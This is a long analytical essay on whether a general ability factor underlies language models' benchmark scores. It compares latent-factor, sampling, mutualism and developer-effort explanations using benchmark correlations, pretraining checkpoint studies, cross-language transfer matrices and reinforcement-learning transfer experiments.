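Ilić and Gignac avoided calling their factor intelligence and left open whether it represents intelligence or achievement. Gignac and a different co-author had argued earlier that an intelligence test must use problems that are new to the test-taker. A test on material someone has studied measures achievement, and language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about the subjects that benchmarks cover.

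Differences in knowledge alone could make scores on all benchmarks correlate positively, a pattern called a positive manifold. A model trained on more and better text will know more law, medicine and history, even if it is no better than other models at solving unfamiliar problems. Kaufman's study of achievement tests showed that scores in different school subjects also yield a general factor.

Tests with unfamiliar problems give mixed results. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests from neuropsychology and gave them to ten models. The models' average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But the picture version of one test, in which the model completes a pattern of shapes, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. That figure is based on at most ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

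ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover, is a cleaner test of how models handle novel problems. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored under 1%. Later that year, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. "Achievement" is therefore a less fitting word for GPT-6 Astra than for the models of 2024.

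One factor also dominates partly because the table leaves out people. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles, but even skilled generalists score 22% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, no better than guessing. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank people and these models correctly on both tests.

A September 2026 version of Epoch's general index has four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicts missing scores much better than a single axis does. The number of axes is less certain, because only 6% of the possible scores exist. The axes became stable only after the developers built in assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything.

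### Later models are better at everything

Each new model is usually better than the last at nearly everything, so two benchmarks can correlate strongly just because scores on both have risen over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured how much this inflates the general factor.

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. All the correlations were still positive, but the first component's share of the variance fell to 77%.

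A short calculation shows where the difference comes from. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. Suppose it accounts for 60% in all five. Any two benchmarks would then correlate at 0.60 even if the models' distances from the line were unrelated. In fact those distances correlated at 0.71 on average, which adds 0.40 × 0.71 = 0.28 and brings the total to 0.88. When *K* benchmarks all correlate at *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K* of the variance:

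with the trend: (1 + 4 × 0.88)/5 = 90%

without the trend: (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5 = 77%

If a single underlying ability improved steadily from year to year, removing the trend would discard that improvement along with the inflation. The 77% is therefore best read as the strength of the general factor among models of similar age.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer also argues that the general factor rose and then fell. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, leaving GPQA Diamond out of the four-benchmark version.

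| Period | Four benchmarks: models | First component | Five benchmarks: models | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% | | |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 7 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 7 | 77% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | | |

The first component's share fell from 92% to 64% as reasoning models arrived, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. But the 64% comes from only four models. Four models can differ in only three independent ways, so the first component takes a large share whatever the scores are. Its share would average roughly 60% even with four completely unrelated benchmarks. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't test this period statistically and calls the result descriptive.

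The fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks has better support. In both periods, the first component was clearly larger than chance would produce. However, Krakauer did not directly test whether the two percentages differ, and seven models per period is still very few. He found a significant change in early 2024 when he added models one at a time, but he concedes that this test can't separate a change in structure from the time trend. This smaller fall also came before the reasoning models, so those models can't have caused it.

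There are more mundane explanations for the fall in correlations. Krakauer rules out the time trend on the grounds that a period lasts only six months, but the earlier period lasted thirteen months, and MATH scores were rising by about 34 points a year. The benchmarks were also getting too easy, with the average score rising from 59% in the earlier period to 80% in the later one. As models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, the real differences between them shrink and chance accounts for more of the remaining variation, which lowers the correlations.

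Krakauer sees trade-offs beneath the general factor, with gains in one skill coming at the expense of another. After he subtracted the first component from the scores of all 19 models, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. This is not good evidence of interference, because the subtraction produces a negative average automatically. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. Five equally variable quantities that always sum to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

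The grouping of the benchmarks is more believable. Competition mathematics groups with graduate science, and school arithmetic groups with programming. When Krakauer removes only the time trend, these pairs correlate at 0.86 and 0.90, while school arithmetic and graduate science correlate at 0.47. Kearns fitted a structured capabilities model to a much larger sample and also found several factors, where a simpler method had found one dominant factor.

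### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds in which a single dimension would dominate benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can improve models only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, each of which takes completely separate work to improve, and developers improve them all because customers want models that can do everything.

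AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict text from the web, then beat specialised systems at one language task after another.

The deep world is close to the latent-factor account, with models in place of people. The contingent world explains the positive manifold by developer effort, which none of the three theories of human intelligence includes. The nearest human equivalent would be parents who pay for tutors in every subject. Their child does well in both French and physics, even though the French lessons did not improve the child's physics. If some families can afford more tutors than others, marks in the two subjects will correlate across children.

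Developer effort even fits Spearman's equation, if g stands for a developer's overall effort and each loading shows how closely the work on one skill follows that overall effort. A defender of the latent-factor account could then fairly call effort the common cause. But effort lies outside the AI model and works through a separate project for each skill. If the developer cancels the physics project, the model stops improving at physics but keeps improving at French as before.

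The evidence for the contingent world comes from Epoch's analysis of benchmarks created since 2023. The first principal component accounted for about half of the variance, and its largest benchmark weights were all positive. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at long practical tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

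Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. In a purely deep world, work on coding agents would have raised mathematics scores just as much as coding scores. Epoch AI treats this result as only slight evidence against such a world, which seems right. Epoch filled in many missing scores from the five most similar models, which could exaggerate the resemblance between models from one company. The latent-factor account also allows for narrower abilities below g.

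Epoch gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to buy this data if every skill improved along with the rest. But the spending doesn't prove that gains fail to transfer, because data for one industry could also improve performance in others and still be worth buying.

### A board game as an unusual test

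Epoch suggests telling the two worlds apart with a benchmark for an unusual skill that models were not trained on. Scores on it should follow general capability in the deep world, but not necessarily in the contingent world, because no developer has invested in that skill. However, outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure that a benchmark qualifies.

Epoch AI's own board-game benchmark comes fairly close. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that researchers chose the game partly because it is obscure. The player explores a wilderness, builds a deck of cards and tries to complete up to 21 objectives. A model plays ten times and can keep notes between games. Only the better of its last two games counts, so it can use the first eight to learn.

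In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), three leading models showed no improvement over 30 games and stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives. They rarely experimented with different decks, although the choice of deck can double the achievable score. Newer models scored higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher. The models had improved in general over that year without getting better at learning from practice.

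Epoch AI took this as evidence that models remained fairly limited by what they had trained on. It added that focused training could plausibly improve the models' play and that companies had probably not prioritized it.

Within months, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. The best of the human players had used the same trick. According to the benchmark's page in early December 2026, leading models scored above the median human on average and occasionally matched the best.

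To measure learning separately from skill, Epoch compares a model's score after ten games with its score when it gets only two. At the end of July, the differences were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten games than with two in one version of the experiment, and other leading models completed two or three more. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, are the first to improve substantially over ten games.

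General scores do not seem to predict this kind of learning precisely. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on it in October. If Astra was among the models that gained two or three objectives, one of these two models learned about twice as much as the other despite their equal general scores.

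A high general score does not guarantee good office work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Still, the models that now learn from practice are also among the most capable in general, as they would be in the deep world. The ability to learn from notes may appear once general capability passes some threshold. Or developers may have begun to train their models to keep and use notes over long tasks, which would fit the contingent world. The scores would look the same either way, and only the developers know what the training included.

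### One correlation, four explanations

The same problem affects every analysis of finished models. The table below gives the values each explanation would need to account for the average correlation of 0.71 that Krakauer found after removing the time trend, assuming for simplicity that all pairs of benchmarks correlate equally. The table is an extrapolation, because none of these studies fits the human theories to AI scores in this way.

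| Explanation | What would make all five benchmarks correlate at 0.71 |
|---|---|
| Latent-factor account | One common cause, with a loading of 0.84 on every benchmark |
| Sampling account | Many independent parts, with each benchmark drawing on a random 71% of them |
| Mutualism account | Five abilities with unrelated limits and couplings of 0.17 |
| Developer effort | Five separate skills, with overall effort accounting for 71% of the variance in each |

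All four explanations predict the same correlations, so testing ten thousand models instead of 19 would not help to choose between them. The groups of benchmarks that Krakauer found don't help either. If competition mathematics and graduate science fall in the same group, the reason could be a narrower ability below g, a larger overlap in the parts they use, a stronger coupling between them, or companies that tend to work on both.

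It is also hard to tell from finished models whether gains transfer across domains, because the models differ in too many ways at once. A newer model is usually larger, has trained on more and better text, and comes from a company with more money to spend. When it beats its predecessor in both mathematics and science, the mathematics training may have improved its performance in science, the extra text may have improved both, or separate teams may have improved each one independently.

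An experiment that trains only one skill could distinguish between the explanations in the table, because they predict different results. If training raised one of the five skills by one standard deviation, each of the others would rise by 0.71 standard deviations in the simplest sampling model, by about 0.35 in the mutualism model once all the skills had finished growing, and not at all if developer effort were the only link between them.

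## How skills emerge together during pretraining

A finished model's scores reveal little about how its skills developed, so researchers can test checkpoints saved during pretraining. These tests can show whether skills appear in a fixed order and whether a model learns one skill faster as another improves. Researchers can then change the training text and repeat the training to find out why.

### The order in which skills appear

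The theory of quanta holds that models learn small pieces of knowledge in order of usefulness. If so, different models should acquire skills in roughly the same order. Emmy Liu, Kaiser Sun and colleagues tested this with 91 simple tasks in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026). Fifty-three of the tasks test one skill each, such as copying a string of letters, naming a country's capital or turning "run" into "running". The other 38 are composites that chain such skills together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating "hola" and spelling the answer backwards.

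They tested nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints each. The checkpoints covered the first trillion tokens of pretraining, or the first 300 billion for the older Pythia models. By their main definition, a skill emerged at the first checkpoint where the model got more than 80% of the answers right.

Copying and simple questions about pronouns came early in every model. Switching between capitals and lower case followed, then word endings, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally multistep arithmetic and most of the composite tasks. The rank correlation between two models' orders, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81.

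That average covers 45 pairs of models, although the nine models listed in the study form only 36. The correlation table also includes a tenth model, Pythia-2.8B. Leaving it out raises the average only from 0.81 to 0.82.

Amber and its sister model Crystal acquired skills in a similar order despite training on different text. Amber trained mostly on ordinary prose, and Crystal on a mixture with a lot of code. The correlation between their orders was 0.87.

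Some of the agreement merely reflects which tasks are hard. Tasks that a model never mastered tie for last place, and twelve of the composites require spelling a word backwards, which the models mostly couldn't do at any point in training. If those twelve came last in every model and the other 79 tasks came in random order, the rank correlation would still be about 0.34. For the correlation to reach 0.81 with those twelve still last, the orders of the other 79 tasks must correlate at about 0.7, so most of the agreement comes from those 79 tasks.

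The shared order also depends on the fixed threshold. When Emmy Liu and colleagues instead measured when each model reached 50% or 80% of its own best score on a task, the average correlation fell to 0.53 and 0.50, respectively. They argue that a weak model can reach half of a poor best score early without really being able to do the task. That is a good reason to prefer fixed thresholds, but the lower correlations mean that the order in which skills become usable is much more similar across models than the order in which they improve most.

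Composites usually emerged after their components. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite emerged no earlier than either component. It emerged before one component in 19 comparisons and before both in three, a violation rate of 29%. The three clearest violations all involved picking out the first letter of a word. The suite has only 38 composites, and Emmy Liu and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at 76 comparisons.

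This ordering, in which a composite skill reaches 80% accuracy after its components, is weak evidence that learning one skill speeds up another. A model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, with unrelated errors, gets both right only 72% of the time, so the composite is still below 80% when both components have passed it. The sampling account would predict the same ordering even if learning one skill had no effect on learning another.

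### Predicting learning curves from the inside of a model

The sampling account has lacked a measure of overlap that doesn't come from the scores, and the same study offers a candidate. For each task, Emmy Liu and colleagues recorded the model's internal state just before it began an answer, then averaged this over the questions it answered correctly to get a long list of numbers called a function vector. Tasks with similar function vectors had similar learning curves.

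They then predicted the learning curve of each of 26 composites from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. The R-squared (the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves) averaged between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model, and the predicted accuracy was off by 7 to 20 percentage points on average. When they used only single-skill tasks for the prediction, it matched the shapes of the curves about as well in most models, but the average error grew by 13.5 points. Composites therefore share something that their components lack, perhaps the chaining itself.

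These figures are less impressive than they look, because any two rising curves correlate. Averaging the other tasks' curves, without using the vectors, might also give good forecasts. The vectors also come from a model that can already do the task at least some of the time, so the method explains past learning but can't yet be used to predict a skill before it exists.

Still, the result slightly favors the sampling account. If tasks share parts, those that look alike inside the model should also follow similar learning curves. A single common cause doesn't explain why they would, although it explains the shared order of emergence equally well if the cause is overall progress and each task has its own difficulty.

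### Why one skill speeds up when another is finished

Skills can also affect each other by competing. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Ziming Liu, Yizhou Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated tasks, one of which came up ten times as often as the other. In each task, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among certain digits was odd or even. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, rather than the roughly ten times as long that its frequency would suggest. Rapid progress on it began only once the network had finished learning the common one, a pattern they call the domino effect.

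Their Resource model explains it by treating the network's parameters as a limited resource that skills compete for:

du<sub>i</sub>/dt = −η p<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub> / (Σ p<sub>j</sub>u<sub>j</sub> + N₀)

Here u<sub>i</sub> is the unlearned part of skill *i*, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0, and p<sub>i</sub> is how often the skill comes up in training. Their product is the strength of the skill's training signal, which is large when the skill is common and mostly unlearned. Σ is the sum of the signals of all the skills, N₀ stands for resources lost to noise, and η (eta) sets the overall speed. The model thus learns each skill at a rate proportional to that skill's share of the total signal.

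Suppose skill A makes up 90% of the training examples, skill B makes up 10%, and N₀ is 0.01. The equation then gives these speeds, in units of η:

| A still unlearned | B still unlearned | Speed of A | Speed of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 93% | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 1% | 60% | 0.11 | 0.76 |

B's own signal shrinks by 40% over this period, but the total signal shrinks by more than 90% because the network now makes few errors on A. The network therefore learns B more than seven times as fast at the end as at the start, even though nothing it learned about A helps with B.

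How strongly skills compete depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters. Under the simplest rule, skills don't interfere with each other, and a rare skill just takes a long time to learn. SignGD changes every parameter by the same amount at each step and uses the errors only to set the direction, so the skill with the strongest signal determines the direction for nearly every parameter. Adam, a popular optimizer, falls between the two. The evidence for the domino effect comes from small networks and simplified models, so its size in a real language model is unknown.

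Ziming Liu and colleagues also extended the model to networks that have more skills to learn than independent directions in which their parameters can move. Each skill corresponds to one direction, so the directions have to overlap. Learning one skill helps another if their directions roughly agree and harms it if they roughly oppose. In simulations with 10 dimensions and up to 100 skills, the network never learned some skills and ended up worse than random guessing on a few.

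Crowding explains interference, which the sampling account could not explain without an extra assumption. If skills share parameters because the network is crowded, some will need the same parameter to move in opposite directions. If this explanation is right, interference should shrink as models get bigger.

### Separating help from competition

Competition between skills can easily look like mutualism. Suppose a network has learned 10% of skill B in each of two training runs, but half of skill A in the first run and 90% in the second. With the numbers used above, B grows at a speed of 0.16 in the first run and 0.47 in the second. A latent change score model would show a strong positive coupling from A to B, even though B grows faster in the second run only because A interferes with it less.

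Ziming Liu and colleagues faced this problem in an experiment with three tasks. Two were easy, and the third could be solved by combining the answers to the first two. The network began to learn the third just after finishing the others, which fits both explanations. The researchers then replaced the third task with an equally complex one unrelated to the first two. The network learned the replacement much later, so the easy tasks must have helped with the original.

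That swap requires an equivalent unrelated task, which is hard to construct for a skill like algebra. A more general test is to train a second model without the data that teaches A. The second model will learn B more slowly if A helps B, and faster if A only competes with B. In the two-skill example, removing A would raise B's starting speed from 0.10 to 0.91.

If both effects are present, the test measures only their net effect. The researcher also has to decide whether to replace the missing data, because any replacement text would compete with B as well. A fair comparison would keep B's examples unchanged and include a third model with the same amount of unrelated text removed from its training data.

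*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) reports a related experiment that withheld practice in B itself instead of the data that teaches A. The models learned to predict moves in chess games, but during training the replies to check appeared only as input, never as moves to predict. When a player was in check, a model trained this way put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a model trained normally. But it had learned a good deal about which legal reply to choose. The legal reply it rated most likely was the move played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the normal model and 30% by chance.

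The rest of the training data had therefore taught the models much of the withheld skill. Even including replies to check in the training data was not essential. Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games without any checks. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies in 65% to 68% of cases, compared with 68% to 71% for normal models.

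Practice on similar positions did not always help, though. When one of these models practised replying to knight checks, which can't be blocked, it improved greatly at that but got slightly worse at positions where blocking was the only legal reply. The same amount of practice on ordinary moves caused the same decline there. The withholding experiments can't measure competition between skills, because the withheld skill had no training signal for other skills to compete with.

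The second half of their experiment resembles a test of coupling. They restored the missing training signal and measured how quickly the models caught up. The most advanced chess models needed under 1% of the data that a new model needs to reach the same level, or 3% to 7.5% including a warm-up phase that did not practise the skill. Among models that still scored close to their minimum on the withheld skill, a measure of progress in the rest of training correctly predicted which of two models would catch up with less data 85% of the time. Their current scores on the skill did so only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, so a head start in visible performance does not explain the faster learning.

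Growth in other skills had thus made this one much faster to learn later, as the mutualism account predicts. But the sampling account can also explain this if the models already had the necessary parts and only had to connect them to their answers. A control experiment favours the sampling account. Marosi and Antal scrambled the labels of the moves, which produced a rule that new models learned just as easily as the real one. Models trained from the same checkpoints as before needed between 2.4 and 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. If earlier training had simply made them faster learners, it should have sped up learning of both rules equally.

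### A measured table of help and interference

The most thorough measurements of how skills affect each other are for languages. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) reports 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. It includes a transfer matrix for 38 languages, a table of how much training on each language changes performance in each of the others.

To measure what French does for German, for example, they trained one model on 42 billion tokens of German and noted its prediction error. They trained a second model on equal amounts of German and French and counted how many tokens it needed, in both languages together, to reach the same error in German. If *d* is the first number and *b* the second, then

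transfer score = (2d − b)/d

The score is zero if both models needed the same amount of German, positive if French reduced the amount needed and negative if French increased it.

| Total tokens the bilingual model needs | German tokens among them | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| 63 billion | 31.5 billion | +0.50 |
| 84 billion | 42 billion | 0 |
| 94 billion | 47 billion | −0.23 |
| 100 billion | 50 billion | −0.39 |

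The last two rows match the average scores that Longpre and colleagues found, −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for languages that don't. At those scores, the typical language needed about 12% and 20% more text, respectively. Some closely related pairs, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Swedish and Norwegian, had positive scores. English was the most useful source, ranking among the best five for 19 of 30 target languages, while Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner.

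This is a data-removal test of the kind described above, since the German model is trained on the bilingual model's data without the French. For most pairs of languages, competition between the two lowers performance more than learning them together improves it.

Only 80 to 90 of the scores are direct measurements. Longpre and colleagues estimated the rest from an experiment that needed less compute, in which they trained a multilingual model further on one language and recorded how its performance on the others changed. These estimates accounted for 85% of the variance in the scores they had measured directly, so the averages are probably sound, but individual scores may be wrong.

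*Interference Matrix* (Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues, 2025) did train a model for every pair of its 83 languages, using very small models that fill in missing words. The only positive effect of one language on another was a slight benefit to Bosnian from Croatian. The result probably overstates the interference, because all models trained for the same number of steps, so a bilingual model presumably got about half as much training in each language as a monolingual one. The score that Longpre and colleagues used corrects for this.

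Both studies found that a shared script reduces interference. Longpre and colleagues found that belonging to the same language family also helps, but Alastruey and colleagues found no such pattern. They also found no less interference between languages with similar internal representations in existing multilingual models. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on function vectors as a measure of overlap, although the two studies measured similarity in different ways.

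### Room in the model

Longpre and colleagues managed to separate help from competition by training models on between 4 and 50 languages at once. They split the error in each language into one part that comes from the model's limited size and another that comes from limited text:

error = floor + A × K<sup>0.11</sup>/N<sup>α</sup> + B × K<sup>−0.04</sup>/D<sup>β</sup>

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text per language. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited model size and text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Doubling the number of languages multiplies the size part by 2<sup>0.11</sup>, an increase of 8%, because more languages have to fit into the same model. It multiplies the text part by 2<sup>−0.04</sup>, a decrease of 3%, because the model learns something about each language from the others.

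Languages help each other, but competition for the model's capacity hides the benefit. According to the formula, training on four times as many languages without losing quality in any of them requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much total text, which is about a third less text per language.

Larger models also showed less interference in the bilingual experiments, as the crowding explanation predicts. Languages that helped each other did so slightly more as models grew, and the scores of pairs that harmed each other moved closer to zero.

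### How the three accounts fare

The transfer matrix is hard to reconcile with the latent-factor account. If training on one language strengthened a common cause of performance in all languages, it should have helped the others, but it hurt most of them. Prediction errors still fall in all of a model's languages as training goes on, so a factor analysis of successive checkpoints would find a strong general factor even among languages that slow each other's progress.

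The mutualism account requires mostly positive couplings, and here the net effects are mostly negative. A defender could argue that Longpre and colleagues found help between languages that was masked by crowding, and that this help should dominate in sufficiently large models. The account is consistent with asymmetry, which the data do show. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A (a correlation of −0.11), and Alastruey and colleagues also found large asymmetries. Welsh, for instance, did little harm to other languages but was harmed a lot by them.

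The sampling account with limited room fits the results best overall. Languages with the same script share many tokens and interfere less with each other, and interference shrinks in bigger models because they have more room. The asymmetry in transfer counts against the simplest version of the account, in which transfer is equal in both directions. That version fits only closely related languages, such as French and Spanish, which had similar effects on each other.

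Languages may be an unusually unfavourable case for transfer, because so much of learning one is learning vocabulary that is useless in another. Mathematics and science have more reasoning in common, but the limited evidence on other skills also suggests little transfer. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) examined general models whose developers had continued pretraining them on large amounts of code or mathematics. The models' other abilities rarely improved and often declined somewhat, though the declines were smaller in larger models.

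### Estimating couplings from checkpoints

No published study appears to have fitted the mutualism equation or a latent change score model to the checkpoints of a language model. Ziming Liu and colleagues can calculate learning curves if they know how common each skill is and which skills depend on which. They describe the reverse problem, working out the dependencies from the curves, as extremely challenging and unsolved.

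A single training run can't show whether two skills are coupled, because nearly every score rises during training and almost any skill will seem to predict the growth of any other. The studies of children and adolescents needed hundreds of people who differed from each other. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of 50 extra training runs of the Pythia models, released by other researchers. But runs of the same model on the same text differ only by chance, and those differences may be too small to reveal a coupling.

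Researchers would do better to train many small models on mixtures that independently vary the amount of text for each skill. Competition between skills could still produce false couplings in such data. But researchers could test the estimated couplings by using them to predict the effect of removing one skill's text entirely, then training a model without that text and comparing the result with the prediction.

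## Transfer between domains in later training

Yang and colleagues measured how skills transfer in post-training. They used reinforcement learning to train four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters. They trained each copy on 5,000 problems from one domain and tested it on all four. They did not write about theories of intelligence, so applying the three theories to their results is an extrapolation.

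The science problems were multiple-choice questions. The logic problems were all riddles in which some people always tell the truth, others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. The puzzles came from a collection of 36 types. The transfer matrix shows how many percentage points each copy gained on each test.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
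| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |
| Score at the start | 36–42% | 8–11% | 20–22% | 2–3% |

All 16 gains are positive, whereas training on one language usually slowed the learning of another during pretraining. Every kind of training substantially improved mathematics, but only puzzle training substantially improved puzzle solving.

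The four copies had barely begun to differ when they were first tested, so the variation in their starting scores gives an idea of the noise. Mathematics scores rose by 24.2 points with logic training and by 20.8 with science training, but the logic run started lower and also finished lower, at 60.6% compared with 62.6%.

### Are the gains proportional?

If the latent-factor account is right, the gains on any two unpractised skills should be in the same ratio, whatever the training was. Science training improved mathematics 5.7 times as much as logic, while puzzle training improved it only 1.4 times as much. As in Spearman's tetrad equation, two products should be equal:

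science to mathematics × puzzles to logic = 20.8 × 12.8 = 266

puzzles to mathematics × science to logic = 18.2 × 3.6 = 66

The first product is four times the second, or three times if all runs get the same average starting score. The logic test has 700 questions, so chance can easily move a score by three points, but that is probably too little to account for the difference between the products.

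A defender of the account could reply that mathematics had levelled off. All four copies finished between 58% and 66%, so almost any training may be enough to reach that range. In the three such comparisons that remain without mathematics as a target, the products differ by factors of only 1.5 to 1.7, which chance could produce. The case against a single common cause therefore depends on the mathematics scores.

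### The two directions of each pair

The simplest version of the sampling account predicts equal transfer in both directions once the scores are on a common scale. Percentage points on different tests aren't comparable, but dividing each gain by the gain from training directly on the tested domain gives a rough common scale.

| Pair | First helps second | Second helps first |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 33% | 81% |
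| Mathematics and logic | 12% | 94% |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 14% | 71% |
| Science and logic | 5% | 49% |
| Science and puzzles | 9% | 68% |
| Logic and puzzles | 13% | 17% |

Only logic and puzzles come close to helping each other equally. Unequal size could explain the imbalance in the other pairs, because a skill with few parts may share nearly all of them with a larger skill, but this is hard to believe for logic and mathematics. Logic training improved mathematics 94% as much as mathematics training did, while mathematics training improved logic only 12% as much as logic training did. For size to explain this difference, logic would have to use about eight times as many parts as mathematics, even though the logic tasks are all a single type of riddle.

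Multiplying the gains around a triangle of domains avoids the problem of scale:

mathematics → science → logic → mathematics: 9.0 × 3.6 × 24.2 = 784

mathematics → logic → science → mathematics: 9.0 × 13.4 × 20.8 = 2,508

Each product contains one gain on each test and one gain from each kind of training, so differences in test difficulty and amount of training cancel out. If only overlap mattered, the products would be equal. In the other three triangles, they differ by factors of 1.7 to 3.9. Noise in the smallest gains could explain much of the difference, so the triangles are only weak evidence against symmetric overlap.

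### Does earlier training help later learning?

The mutualism account predicts that a model already better at mathematics will gain more from science training. Yang and colleagues also trained copies on one domain and then another. The next table compares each result with the result of training on the second domain alone.

| Trained first on | Then mathematics | Then science | Then logic | Then puzzles |
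|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | | +2.5 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| Science | −5.0 | | −7.6 | +1.7 |
| Logic | +0.1 | −0.2 | | +0.1 |
| Puzzles | −3.1 | +0.7 | −1.1 | |
| Score without earlier training | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 20.2% |

Seven of the 12 effects are negative and the average is −1.2 points, whereas mutualism predicts mostly gains. Many of the effects are too small to mean anything, but the three largest are all losses. Scores in mathematics and logic were close enough to the maximum to hide some benefit. Scores in science and puzzles had plenty of room to rise, but the six effects on them average only +0.5 points.

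These scores aren't comparable with those in the transfer matrix. The copy trained only on mathematics scored 66.3% in the matrix and 82.8% here, which suggests that the measurement changed.

The second round of training also affected what the model had learned in the first, and nine of those 12 effects were negative. The largest came from mathematics training after science training, which cut the science score from 38.3% to 25.4%, about the score expected from guessing. Yet mathematics training had raised the untrained model's science score by 9 points. Neither a fixed amount of overlap nor a fixed coupling can explain both results. The later mathematics training may have overwritten some of the science skill or weakened the habit of answering with a letter.

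The order mattered even more with three domains. Training on logic, then mathematics, then science gave an average score of 70.0%, compared with 56.3% for the reverse order. Mixing all three from the start gave 71.9%. Mixed training beat single-domain training in science, logic and puzzles but was two to three points worse in mathematics.

The mixed runs are the best evidence here for mutualism, since children also practise their skills at the same time, but the result fits the sampling account equally well. Mixing would give extra practice to the parts that domains share, and it prevents training on the last domain from overwriting what was learned in the others.

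### Drawing out what the model already knew

Yang and colleagues suggest that mathematics improves easily because the model had already seen a lot of it in pretraining. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in larger models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained each copy of a model on 3,000 examples from one of six domains. Mathematics, code and science, all common in pretraining, improved after training in other domains. Logic, reading tables and predicting what a program will output improved mainly after training in the same domain.

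Training in other domains also improved scores on easy mathematics and coding tests much more than on hard ones. When Cheng and colleagues restricted mathematics training to harder problems, scores were 5.9 points higher on a hard mathematics competition than with unrestricted training, but 9.2 points lower on an easy coding test.

The strongest sign that training can draw out existing skill comes from training with random rewards. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues used such rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so most of the ability must have been there already. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

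Yang and colleagues used the same test, and science, logic and puzzle training raised their model's score by 18 to 24 points. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by about as much. This makes the mathematics column poor evidence of shared skill, although the models differ and the gains may have different sources.

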